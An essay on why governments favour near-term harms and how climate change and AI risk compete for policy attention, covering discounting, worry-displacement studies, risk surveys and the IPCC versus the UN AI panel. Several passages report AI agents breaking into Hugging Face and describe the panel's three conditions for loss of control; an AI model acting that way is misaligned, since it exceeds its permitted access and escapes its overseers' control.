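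The politicians responded to the extra short-term disruption, but the time left before their next election made no detectable difference, contrary to a common assumption about democracies. Those who thought voters focused on the long term were significantly more likely to choose the new bridge, and the extra disruption mostly affected the choices of those who thought voters were impatient. In 2022, 48% leaned towards thinking that voters focus on the short term, and 35% towards thinking that they focus on the long term. It is unclear whether these beliefs shaped the politicians' choices, since a politician who wants a new bridge may come to believe that voters want one too.

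Politicians may underestimate voters. In interviews for *Politicians' theories of voting behavior*, nearly 1,000 politicians in 11 countries took a more pessimistic view of how people vote than citizens did. Legislators also typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparation, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. If they are wrong, they may be neglecting prevention to please voters who would have supported it. However, Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness did not win votes, so legislators could misjudge what voters want and still correctly predict how they will vote.

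The bridge experiment probably understates how reluctant politicians would be to pay for AI safety. Engineers can estimate how long a bridge will last, but nobody can give a minister a comparable figure for what a new AI testing programme would prevent.

### How much does discounting explain?

Economists usually count a future harm as smaller than the same harm today, partly because money invested now would grow. At a yearly discount rate r, a harm H that occurs in t years has a present value of H / (1 + r)^t. At 3% a year, a harm of 100 billion is worth about 86 billion today if it occurs in five years and about 23 billion if it occurs in 50. The rate matters far more over the longer period. At 5%, the nearer harm is worth about 78 billion and the distant one about 9 billion.

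At a discount rate of 3%, an AI disaster in five years would count for almost four times as much as climate damage in 50 years if the two were equally likely and each cost 100 billion. A government might still put climate first because it considers the AI disaster much less likely. If the climate damage were certain, the two harms would have equal present value when the chance of the AI disaster was about 26%. Two advisers who agreed on the discount rate would therefore rank the risks differently if one put that chance at 1% and the other at 40%.

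Discounting also explains less about the neglect of climate change than these figures might suggest. If a government could avert the harm in 50 years by spending 10 billion now, it should do so at a 3% discount rate, because the harm is worth 23 billion today. Healy and Malhotra's estimate of a $15 return already included a 4% interest rate, and the federal government still spent about 15 times as much on relief as on preparedness. When a government turns down prevention that is worthwhile even after discounting, it must have some other reason.

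### Time inconsistency and independent bodies

A government that decides to act on a distant harm cannot make its successors continue. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977 and called it time inconsistency. A plan that is best today may no longer look best to those in charge when it has to be carried out.

Suppose a government announces that its carbon tax will rise every year for 20 years, hoping that steelmakers will invest in cleaner furnaces. In the eighth year fuel prices jump, and freezing the tax becomes popular. Steelmakers can foresee this from the start, so they may never buy the furnaces, and the policy can fail even if no government ever breaks the promise.

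Sprinz and Tørstad reviewed 72 articles on long-term climate and environmental policy, published in 21 journals between 2009 and 2025. One of the three main themes they found was why policymakers put near harms ahead of distant ones. Some of the research they cover suggests that long-term promises can backfire. If fossil-fuel producers expect strict rules later, they may extract more now, an effect known as the Green Paradox, though high extraction costs and limited spare capacity often weaken it in practice. In a game-theoretic model by Johannes Urpelainen, a government that favours climate action adopts stronger policies when it expects an opponent to replace it.

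A common proposal is to set a long-term rule and have an independent body apply it, as many countries have done with inflation targets and central banks. Randall Stone, a political scientist, argued for delegating long-term problems to experts and institutions that are averse to risk. Governments have been much less willing to do this for climate change than for inflation. Sprinz and Tørstad note that even the EU has never created autonomous regulators for climate or the environment. One likely reason is that a climate regulator with real power would decide which industries shrink. Some researchers also think climate policy needs more political conflict, because opponents of fossil fuels must mobilise people to win.

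AI policy has the same problem over a shorter period. President Biden's successor, for example, revoked his executive order on safety testing. Promises about future dangers would be even harder to keep. A government might pledge to halt the training of any model that could help people build biological weapons. But by the time tests identified such a model, it might also be extremely valuable, and a foreign competitor might be close behind. Developers who expect the government to break this pledge have less reason to prepare for a halt.

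An independent AI regulator could keep such a pledge more easily, since its officials would not face voters. But its record would be harder to check than a central bank's. Anyone can compare a central bank's record with the published inflation rate, while there is no equally accepted measure of how dangerous an AI system is. Politicians would therefore have to give the regulator wide discretion, which would make them less willing to create it and quicker to overrule it.

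### Who pays for prevention?

Democracies do sometimes accept costs now for larger gains later. As Sheffer and colleagues note in their bridge study, the political scientist Alan Jacobs has argued that theories of extreme short-term bias cannot explain why. Jacobs set out three conditions for such policy investments in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011). Politicians must be electorally safe enough to survive anger about the immediate costs, and they must expect the policy to bring society greater long-run benefits. They also need institutions that let them overcome organised groups that would bear the costs.

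Jared Finnegan's comparisons of climate policy across countries support the view that the conditions about electoral safety and organised opposition matter. Sprinz and Tørstad report his finding that countries invest more in climate policy if they have proportional electoral systems and closer cooperation between industry and the state. Under proportional rules, a party that loses a few percent of the vote loses roughly the same share of seats, whereas under British or American rules a small swing can remove it from power. Regular negotiation with industry lets a government offer firms something in return for accepting costs.

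Sprinz and Tørstad also cite Finnegan's later work as evidence that strong electoral competition can undermine long-term commitments. This need not conflict with the finding that Canadian politicians ignored the election date, because how much politicians fear losing may depend more on the size of their majority than on how soon the election is.

Close ties with industry can also obstruct climate policy. According to one study in the review, a narrow coalition of economic interest groups in Finland works with like-minded ministries to influence climate policy. Whether cooperation helps may depend on which industries are involved.

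Researchers used to explain weak climate policy mainly by free-riding, the temptation for each country to let others cut emissions. Sprinz and Tørstad find that since the Paris Agreement, researchers have paid more attention to conflict within countries between those who gain from the energy transition and those who lose. Sprinz and Tørstad cite two cases that show why compensation matters. In Spain, an agreement to support coal-mining areas as the industry closed won votes among the affected workers. In Milan, people affected by a ban on polluting cars received no compensation and shifted towards the populist Lega party.

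The review covers what scholars have studied, which can change even when the underlying problem does not. Free-riding may still limit what governments agree to internationally, even if domestic opposition better explains why a particular carbon tax failed.

AI regulation would also place most of the direct cost of mandatory testing or delayed releases on a few developers, while everyone would share the benefit of avoiding a disaster. Developers' suppliers and customers, such as chipmakers, data-centre builders and businesses that rely on AI, could join them in opposing it. In the United States, firms outside the highest-emitting industries did most of the lobbying against climate policy, because many supply fossil-fuel companies or buy from them. But some companies might favour regulation. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply have lobbied for climate rules that hurt their domestic rivals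 more, and large AI developers may be able to afford safety tests that small ones cannot.

Competition between states probably matters more for AI than for climate change. A government that slows its own AI companies may fear becoming weaker than a military rival, which does not usually happen to a country that cuts emissions alone. President Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China reflects this worry. The domestic explanations that climate research has moved towards may therefore be a poor guide to AI.

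### Near-term priorities in African AI policy

Governments can also favour near harms over distant ones within AI policy. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements about AI that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also assessed the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union's strategy.

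One study of 14 national AI strategies separated proximate risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, from structural risks. Structural risks include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the weakening of human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. All 14 strategies strongly emphasised economic development. The study rated attention to safety as high in only two, those of Nigeria and Morocco, and low in six. Where governments did discuss safety, they mostly discussed proximate risks.

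Iluobe and Selvan suggest that proximate risks get more attention partly because they have identifiable victims and fit existing regulation. A deepfake can also damage a politician directly. No single ministry is obviously responsible for a gradual loss of human oversight, and its victims would be much harder to identify. A structural risk could therefore get less attention even if the harm were only a few years away.

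The sample is small, unrepresentative and hand-coded, and it omits some material because of language barriers. The boundary between the paper's categories is also blurred. The paper lists Kenya's concerns about data colonialism and the power of digital platforms as proximate risks, although both are partly about concentrated power. Because the sample includes only documents in which AI was a central subject, the results cannot show how these governments rank AI against climate change or disease.

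A focus on near-term harm is not necessarily a mistake. Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models, according to a figure Iluobe and Selvan cite. A government in Lusaka or Dakar can act against election disinformation at home but has little influence over how American or Chinese companies train their most advanced systems. Iluobe and Selvan conclude instead that African governments should push harder for a place in international AI safety forums before others settle the rules. A comparison with speeches from countries that build such systems would help show whether the focus comes from limited influence or from a general preference for near-term problems.

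## Whether concern about AI displaces concern about climate

When a budget is fixed, more money for AI leaves less for climate change. Public concern might work the same way, so that people who start worrying about AI worry less about the climate. Politicians would then have less reason to act on climate change, even though it is just as dangerous. Most of the relevant evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave almost everyone a new threat to think about within weeks.

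### Worry and attention

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea of a "finite pool of worry" to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The hypothesis is that people have limited emotional resources, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, distinguish it from the "finite pool of attention" hypothesis, that more attention to one threat leaves less for others.

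A person can pay less attention to a threat without worrying about it any less. Someone whose mother is in hospital may not read about the climate for a month, yet give a pollster the same answer as before about how worrying climate change is. The difference matters to politicians because voters who are worried but not paying attention might support a climate law if asked, but probably wouldn't notice if the government delayed it.

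According to a rival theory, affect generalisation, worry spreads from one threat to another. If so, people who become afraid of AI might also worry more about the climate.

Before the pandemic, several studies supported the finite pool of worry hypothesis. During the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, more people doubted that climate change was real or severe. Research after Japan's 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident found that people had become more anxious about nuclear accidents but less anxious about global warming and chemical food additives. The cause is hard to isolate in such studies, because a recession also changes governments, news coverage and political argument.

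### Tests during Covid-19

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into the country's lockdown. Two smaller surveys had already suggested that concern about climate change had not fallen, but they questioned different people each time, so a change in who answered could have hidden a real fall.

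Evensen and colleagues asked four questions about how serious climate change was, and the answers to three did not change significantly. On the fourth, about how serious it was for respondents and their families, perceived seriousness fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that people were causing it. When asked in June 2020 which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19. When asked about the UK alone, 42% chose climate change and 43% chose Covid-19.

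Attention to climate fell in the early months of the pandemic. In a collection of about 124 million tweets from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

The months between the two surveys also included school strikes for the climate, Extinction Rebellion protests, wildfires in Australia and a British law committing the country to net-zero emissions. These could have raised concern and so masked a fall caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, because few respondents had been involved in the protests and those who had heard about such events did not change their views more than others. A bigger limitation is that the questions were about beliefs, and people can still believe that climate change is serious while worrying about it less.

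In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) analysed a Norwegian survey in which 7,998 people said how worried they were about climate change in January 2020, before COVID-19 reached Norway, and again a year later. Average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale in the full samples, which include people who answered only once. The fall was significant only among people born before 1980.

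Among the 2,065 respondents they could check, Gregersen and colleagues found that worry about climate change had not fallen more in people who were more afraid of infection. It should have if fear of the virus had displaced worry about the climate. People who worried more about infection were slightly more worried about climate change, perhaps because some people worry more about threats in general.

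The Norwegian result would be stronger evidence against a finite pool of worry if the respondents had been more afraid of the virus. Norway had relatively few cases, and most people were not very worried about catching it, so there may have been little new worry to displace worry about the climate. The survey questions also covered only infection. If someone worried less about the climate because they had lost a job in the lockdown, the analysis would not have detected it.

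Sisco and colleagues compared the United States, Italy and China, and measured worry and attention separately. They asked people about several threats, including terrorism and economic problems, and tracked Twitter and the news. As worry about Covid-19 and attention to it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. A large survey that followed Americans over time gave the same result. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, which fits affect generalisation better than a finite pool of worry. Some respondents thought that the pandemic and climate change were connected, but that belief did not fully explain the pattern.

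The largest recorded fall in attention was on Facebook. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that American users shared from August 2019 to December 2020. On a typical day before 24 March 2020, 0.25% of the links were about climate change. From then until early August the figure was 0.05%, a drop of 80%. The number of climate links fell too, so the drop in their share was not simply the result of more posts about COVID-19.

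Climate links briefly recovered that autumn during record wildfires, most strongly in the western states. The pandemic was far from over, so people could evidently return to climate when an event prompted them to, even with another major issue competing for their attention.

Spisak and colleagues concluded that campaigners should present climate change, pandemics and other crises as connected, so that the issues stop competing. In effect, they argue for bundling the issues under a shared label. Their data show why campaigners might want such a label, but the researchers did not test whether it would work.

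### Why studies of tweets disagree

Two analyses of Twitter support the finite pool of worry hypothesis. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes the abstract of a study covering 2019 to 2021, which found that climate tweets became less negative and contained less fear and anger as Covid-19 cases and deaths rose. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the period to 2018–2022 and scored nearly 24 million tweets using three standard lists of emotional words. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions declined during surges of the virus, even after the analysis accounted for climate news coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 presidential election. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

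Daily data can reveal changes that the British and Norwegian surveys would have missed. Those surveys took place a year or more apart, so worry could have dipped for several weeks in between and then recovered.

But the tone of tweets about climate change also depends on who is tweeting. Suppose that ten people tweet about the climate on a normal day and six of them sound afraid. During a surge, four of those six tweet about the virus instead. Only two of the remaining six climate tweeters sound afraid, so the share falls from 60% to 33% because attention has shifted, even though nobody has become less worried about the climate. To rule this out, researchers would need to follow the same users over time.

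The surveys are therefore better evidence about worry, and together they suggest that a new threat displaces little of it, at least for long. The evidence that a new threat displaces attention is much stronger, since Twitter data, Facebook data and people's own reports all support this.

Voters who think less about the climate could also become less supportive of climate policy, even if they remain just as worried. Gregersen and colleagues describe an American experiment by Bostrom and colleagues in which people tended to support policies on whichever threat they were focusing on, climate change or Covid-19.

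### How far the pandemic is a guide to AI

None of these studies measured concern about AI, and its effect may differ from the pandemic's. Covid-19 closed schools and kept people at home. AI has disrupted most people's daily lives far less, so it probably draws less attention away from climate change at any one time. However, it could draw attention away for longer if new products and incidents keep it in the news.

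Concern about climate change may also be unusually hard to displace. Evensen and colleagues suggest that for many British people it has become a "permanent member" of the pool of worry, because attitudes tend to settle as a subject becomes familiar. That could explain why concern fell after 2008 but not in 2020. Fewer people have held views about AI risk for long, so by the same reasoning concern about AI should be easier to displace.

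AI could still reduce concern about the climate indirectly, by putting many people out of work. The loss of income might have the same effect as the recession after 2008, even if no one feared AI itself.

### Extinction headlines and AI's present harms

A similar dispute exists within AI policy, where some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were American, except in the second experiment, which also included British participants.

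Participants saw either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, AI's immediate harms, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

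The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

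One result, from the second experiment, pointed towards distraction. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, enough that some results would look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment, the largest, did not reproduce it.

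These experiments compared two kinds of AI risk and did not test whether concern about AI reduces concern about climate change. The questionnaires included questions about the importance of other societal issues, but the article's results cover only the risks and benefits of AI.

Displacement might be more likely between AI and climate change than between two dangers from AI. A headline about AI destroying humanity may also remind people of deepfakes and lost jobs, but it gives them no particular reason to think of floods. To test this, researchers could show AI headlines to a random half of their participants and unrelated news to the rest, then ask everyone how worried they were about climate change and how they would divide a fixed sum between several risks. Those who saw the AI headlines might well be as worried about climate change as the others but allocate less money to it.

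Reading five headlines is also a weak substitute for years of news, and the participants were members of the public rather than policymakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers them inconclusive about institutions, where funding, expertise and regulators' attention are at stake. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Governments may be easier to distract than individuals because national leaders take up only a few issues at a time.

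### AI and climate change in the news

Felix Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* compares how often more than 1,600 English-language news outlets mentioned AI and climate change between January 2025 and June 2026. About 10% of stories mentioned AI, about 2% mentioned climate change, and about 0.05% mentioned both.

That overlap is smaller than chance would produce. If the two subjects appeared independently, 10% of climate stories would mention AI. Those stories would make up 0.2% of all stories, four times the actual figure. The small overlap is surprising given the public argument over how much energy AI data centres use. Simon also cites an eight-country survey by Waqas Ejaz and others, in which only 35% of respondents thought the media explained well how AI could help tackle climate change. News audiences will mostly encounter AI and climate change as separate issues.

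Mentions of AI are a poor measure of concern about its risks, because a review of a phone with an AI camera counts as an AI story, and so does a report on a chipmaker's profits. Coverage of AI's dangers must be well below 10%.

Simon writes that climate change has almost dropped out of the news. His figures show a large gap between AI and climate coverage, but they begin more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so they do not show how the gap developed. Even if a longer record showed AI coverage rising while climate coverage fell, it would not prove that one had caused the other.

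If AI coverage took space from every other subject in proportion, even a large rise would reduce climate change's share of stories only slightly. Suppose AI grew from 1% to 10% of all stories. Everything else would fall from 99% to 90%, losing about 9% of its former share, and climate change would go from 2% to about 1.8%. If climate coverage had halved over the same period, proportional crowding-out would explain less than a fifth of the fall.

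The same calculation applies to British tweets in 2020. Covid-19 appeared in only about 1.5% of them, so it could not have halved the share about the climate by displacing all subjects evenly. People who normally tweeted about the climate may have been especially likely to switch to the virus. But there was also less climate news to discuss, because lockdowns stopped street protests and governments postponed that year's UN climate summit. So even during the pandemic, some of the fall in attention to the climate may have had little to do with competition between worries.

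Wars, elections and trade disputes also compete for news space. Under Downs's issue-attention cycle, interest in climate change would fade after a peak even without a rival issue. Causation could also run the other way, with editors giving more space to AI because readers had already tired of climate stories.

A better test would use sudden AI news unrelated to the climate, such as the release of a new model. If climate coverage regularly fell in the following days, after allowing for storms, summits and other major news, displacement would be the most likely explanation. The larger Twitter study used this approach with surges of Covid-19.

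### Three rankings from 2026

Surveys of leaders and experts are another possible sign of displacement, but three published in 2026 gave quite different results. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The United Nations' second survey, published in September, again found that respondents considered climate inaction the most important of 28 risks, although concern about AI had risen sharply since 2024. A month later, the polling company Ipsos and the insurer AXA reported in the *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) that experts had ranked AI above climate change for the first time.

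| | World Economic Forum | United Nations | Ipsos and AXA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of ranking | Severity over two and ten years | Likelihood and severity combined | Leading emerging risks |
| AI | 30th over two years, 5th over ten | Sharp rise since 2024, when it was 17th | 1st for experts, 2nd for the public |
| Climate | Extreme weather 4th over two years, 1st over ten | Climate inaction 1st | 2nd for experts, 1st for the public |

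Time horizon makes a large difference to how highly AI ranks as a risk. In a single World Economic Forum survey, AI rose further between the two-year list and the ten-year list than any other risk. The Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as fairly distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as misinformation and armed conflict.

AI ranked eighth in the Forum's list for 2026 but 30th over two years, probably because the questions were worded differently. For 2026, respondents chose the one risk most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale, according to the World Economic Forum's account of its method. About 4% chose AI, or roughly 50 of the 1,302 people who answered, which was enough for eighth place. For the longer periods, respondents scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores. A risk that alarms a few people but not most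 will rank much higher when each person picks one risk than when scores are averaged.

The UN's method favours dangers that people regard as certain. Suppose a respondent gives climate inaction 7 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and gives AI 4 and 7. Multiplying the two numbers puts climate ahead by 35 to 28, but on severity alone AI leads by 7 to 5. In the UN's first survey, most respondents thought that climate inaction was already doing significant harm, so its likelihood was hardly in doubt.

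AXA's use of the word "emerging" may have had the opposite effect, leading some experts to place AI first because it was newer, without thinking it more dangerous than climate change. Climate change has been on governments' agendas since the 1980s, while AI has changed rapidly in a few years. Of the experts who put AI among their top risks, 54% considered it rapidly emerging.

The lists also divide the risks differently. AXA has one category for climate change and another for AI and big data. The World Economic Forum splits environmental risks into several entries. Extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems take the top three places in its ten-year ranking. If these three counted as a single risk, AI would move from fifth to third even though no one's views had changed. The Forum also lists misinformation and cyber insecurity separately from AI, although AI contributes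 to both.

When respondents can choose only one risk, splitting a category can change which risk comes first. If 30 people out of 100 are most worried about climate and 20 about AI, climate comes first. If the survey splits climate into extreme weather and Earth-system change, and 15 people choose each, AI comes first.

Some of the disagreement may reflect timing. The Forum collected its answers in August and September 2025, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while AXA published its results after the break-in. AI rose from fourth to first among AXA's experts and from seventh to second among the public between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Who responded also matters, since AXA's experts and the public ranked different risks first in the 2026 edition.

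None of the three surveys provides much evidence that concern about AI is displacing concern about climate change. When one risk moves up a ranking, another has to move down, so climate change could rank second among AXA's experts even if they were as concerned about it as ever.

Severity scores are more informative than rankings because they can all rise together. According to the World Economic Forum, the scores of all environmental risks fell, so respondents had become less concerned about them in absolute terms. But AI was still near the bottom of the two-year list. Geoeconomic confrontation, economic downturn and inflation rose the most on that list, by eight places each. If anything displaced environmental risks in the short term, it is more likely to have been conflict between major economies and fear of a recession than AI.

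The UN's results are similar. Biological risks and new pandemics fell most in importance, while climate inaction kept its place. Large-scale war rose most in perceived imminence, climbing 16 places, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). Biodiversity decline fell 17 places on the same measure.

Respondents to the UN and AXA surveys ranked the risks differently, but both groups saw institutions as poorly prepared for AI. UN respondents ranked AI 24th of 28 risks by how ready multilateral institutions were to handle it. Of the experts in the AXA survey who ranked AI among their top risks, 9% thought public authorities were well prepared for it, and in Europe only 3% did.

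Few of the people in these surveys make government policy. The World Economic Forum's respondents come from universities, business, government, international organisations and civil society. The UN surveyed about 1,300 people from a similar mix of backgrounds in 155 countries, about eight per country. If a quarter of them worked in government, there would be about two officials per country, and most officials have no say in how a cabinet ranks climate change against AI. AXA surveyed two groups, experts and members of the public.

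Policymakers may still share the views of the people around them. In the Forum's results, every group of respondents, including those from governments, ranked environmental risks as the top concern over the next ten years. But the respondents did not have to find money to address the risks they ranked highly or take it from anything else.

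## Why climate and AI are handled by separate institutions

In most governments, environment and energy officials work on climate change, while technology and security officials work on AI. The two groups answer to different ministers, consult different scientists and attend different UN meetings. Some of this separation reflects differences between the problems. Much of the rest comes from history and from the objections governments would face if they combined the work.

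### How the two problems differ

In *Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems*, Ojanen (2024) criticised grouping climate change, infrastructure and new technologies together as "long-term problems" without enough attention to how they differ. Ojanen compared climate change and AI on eight attributes that affect how governments can manage a problem: scientific certainty, spatiality, temporality, linearity, path dependence, accountability, capacity to address the problem, and cost. AI has changed a great deal since 2024, so we can usefully test the comparison against evidence from late 2026.

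Scientists are much more certain about climate change than about the dangers of AI. All ten of the United Kingdom's warmest years on record have occurred since 2003, according to the *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report*. When the UN's scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report in July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This difference affects what kind of institution a government can build, because a climate ministry can set a target in tonnes of carbon dioxide and track its progress, while an AI office has no comparable unit for measuring its own.

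Spatiality refers to where a risk's causes and harms occur. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Texas warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Gujarat. The most advanced AI comes from a few companies in a few countries, but a failure can spread across borders. The UN panel made this point in a September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which it summarised in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

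Climate change and AI differ in when they cause harm. Climate damage has already begun and will build up over decades. Serious harm from AI could arrive within years, as many respondents to the UN's first survey expected, and some of it might be permanent.

Linearity means that harm grows in proportion to its cause. Global temperature rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide emitted by people, although a tipping point such as the collapse of an ice sheet would break the pattern. AI is less likely to cause harm gradually. According to the panel's press release, loss of control could occur if an AI system has a goal that its developers did not intend, is capable enough to act on that goal, and operates in surroundings that leave it free to do so. If one of these conditions is missing, the other two may do little damage. Giving an AI agent internet access could therefore suddenly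 turn a harmless flaw into a serious incident.

Path dependence, the way early choices limit later ones, is a bigger problem for climate policy than for AI policy. A new coal plant may run for forty years. Developers can replace an AI model in months, but hospitals and businesses that have reorganised their work around AI would find it hard to give up.

Accountability is easier to establish for AI than for climate change. Billions of people have contributed to climate change over more than a century, so courts struggle to connect a particular flood to a particular emitter. California could sue a single company over the Hugging Face break-in. Tracing responsibility would be harder if a developer had published a model for anyone to download and a stranger had modified it.

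Governments have more capacity to address climate change than AI risks, in that they know how to cut most emissions with existing technologies such as wind turbines, nuclear plants and electric cars. For AI, the panel found that safeguards were advancing more slowly than capabilities, so a government could spend heavily and still not know whether it could control the most advanced systems.

The costs also differ. Cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the energy system, whereas testing AI models is cheap. The bigger potential drawback of AI safety is delay, because a country that holds back a powerful model may give up economic or military advantages.

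Ojanen concluded that climate change involves a more evident conflict between generations than AI does, and might therefore be the harder long-term problem to govern. The claim about generations still looks right. A 60-year-old who pays for emission cuts today will see few of the benefits, but could easily live long enough to suffer from an AI disaster. It is less clear that this makes climate change harder to govern. A government that wants to limit AI can appeal to voters' own interests, but it has to act on poor evidence and without proven safeguards, while rivals may not wait. Those obstacles look larger after the events of 2026 than they did in 2024.

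Ojanen also found that both problems could lock in irreversible harm in extreme scenarios, such as climate tipping points or misaligned advanced AI, and recommended precautionary measures. The claim about AI now has somewhat more support because, according to the panel, the Hugging Face break-in combined all three conditions for loss of control in a real system rather than a laboratory. But people stopped the agents, so the incident is not an example of lock-in. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not accept the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

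### Treaties, ministries and experts

Climate change already had its own laws, advisers and negotiators when AI reached national agendas. In Britain, the Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to assess climate risks every five years, according to a background note by Highland Council in Scotland. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the government, published the latest independent assessment in May 2026. Each assessment gives climate officials a deadline and a chance to ask for money. Britain still has no dedicated AI act, so AI officials cannot rely on a similar routine.

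Climate scientists work mostly in universities and public institutes, whereas companies fund much of the research on AI. Four of the UN AI panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article and negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that governments disagreed about how independent of them the panel should be, but widely agreed that it needed protection from big technology companies.

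The UN's scientific panels for climate change and AI work quite differently.

| | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess climate change, its impacts and possible responses | Assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses |
| Authors | Volunteer experts, many of them from lists that governments draw up | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years |
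| Role of governments | Approve summaries for policymakers line by line | Appoint the members, with no power to approve reports |
| Publication | A full assessment every six to seven years | One report a year, plus short briefs |
| Link to negotiations | Informs talks under the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement | Presents its report to the Global Dialogue, which has no treaty behind it |

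Governments are involved in the IPCC's work almost from start to finish. *IPCC report writing process*, by Hicks and Ward, explains that the panel's officers select authors partly from lists supplied by governments and observer organisations. At the end, government delegates discuss each summary for policymakers line by line until they agree. The scientists who drafted it attend to make sure that any changes fit the underlying report, according to the IPCC (2024). Delegates accept the much longer full report without a line-by-line discussion.

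A government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC summary will find it awkward to dispute that sentence in climate negotiations. The summaries use short sentences and figures so that their messages can be repeated in ministers' speeches and UN talks, though some countries play a much larger part in writing and approving them than others (Hughes 2024, *The Politics of Approval*). Experts have credited the IPCC's 2013–14 reports with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C (Keating 2026, *Q&A*).

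The same involvement lets governments delay the IPCC's work. Since 2024 they have been arguing about whether its next three main reports should all appear before the end of the "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's formal review of collective progress, in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in asking for the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come out afterwards. Supporters of a slower timetable say developing countries need more time to review the drafts. In October 2026, governments failed to agree for the sixth time in a row at a meeting in Addis Ababa (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026).

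They also left Addis Ababa without a budget. At an online session in early December, they settled the budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that they would have to decide by the end of 2026 for the reports to be published in time for the stocktake. If Skea was right, at least some of the reports will now be too late for it.

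The AI panel can work much faster. Its members took office on 12 February 2026, released their preliminary report on 1 July, and published their brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September, about two months after it happened. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, calls for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and includes no stage at which governments negotiate the reports' text.

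However, this also means that no government has committed itself to what the panel writes. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, voted against appointing the members, as did Paraguay. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The resolution does not explain how members should prepare reports or handle disagreements, and Britain's representative urged them to agree on procedures and publish them. Oweke adds that the short briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

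The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging, which do not include keeping control of advanced AI: AI's promise for development, unequal access to computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

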